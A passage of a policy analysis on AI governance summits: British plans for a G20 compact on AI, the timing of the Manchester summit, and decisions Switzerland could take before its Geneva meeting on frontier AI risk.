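The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, predicts that Britain will struggle with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. The British government has spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If the full G20 refused the compact, such a coalition could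 still publish common tests, but the United States and China might stay out, as they did with the Paris Call.

The Manchester summit in November 2027 is also late. It opens four days after the one-year deadline that António Guterres gave governments to develop a common framework. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting, as Head Topics reported in *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026).

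Britain's plans could lead Switzerland to leave frontier risk to others. That would be reasonable for a G20 member, but Switzerland, Kenya and Barbados are not in the G20. The June meeting in Geneva would be more useful if it included a discussion of the British institute's standards with countries outside the G20, which would leave five months to change the standards before the Manchester meeting.

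### Decisions to watch before June 2027

Rösti told Blick that Switzerland did not want to negotiate anything unfinished, so organisers will probably settle the main text before delegates arrive, much as they did for New Delhi. These decisions should reveal Geneva's design well before the opening speeches:

- **Invitations:** A restricted session on frontier AI, with published criteria for taking part, would mean two tracks.
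- **The programme:** A session in which companies and governments report on the promises made in Seoul would mean a fixed safety item, especially if the United Arab Emirates agreed to repeat it in 2028. It would matter less if popular events ran at the same time.
- **The draft declaration:** A separate text on frontier models for a smaller group to sign would also suggest two tracks. One text with a paragraph on "safe use" would suggest a broad forum and little more.
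- **Referral to another body:** If Switzerland sends the subject to the G20 or another small group, it has chosen separate forums. If it asks the safety institutes to do the work, it has chosen technical bodies, and the test is whether ministers set a date to consider the results.
- **Staff:** A team that moves on to the 2028 summit would make any of these arrangements more likely to last.

If Switzerland has taken none of these steps by the spring, attention to frontier risk will be about as well protected at the Geneva summit as it was at the New Delhi summit.
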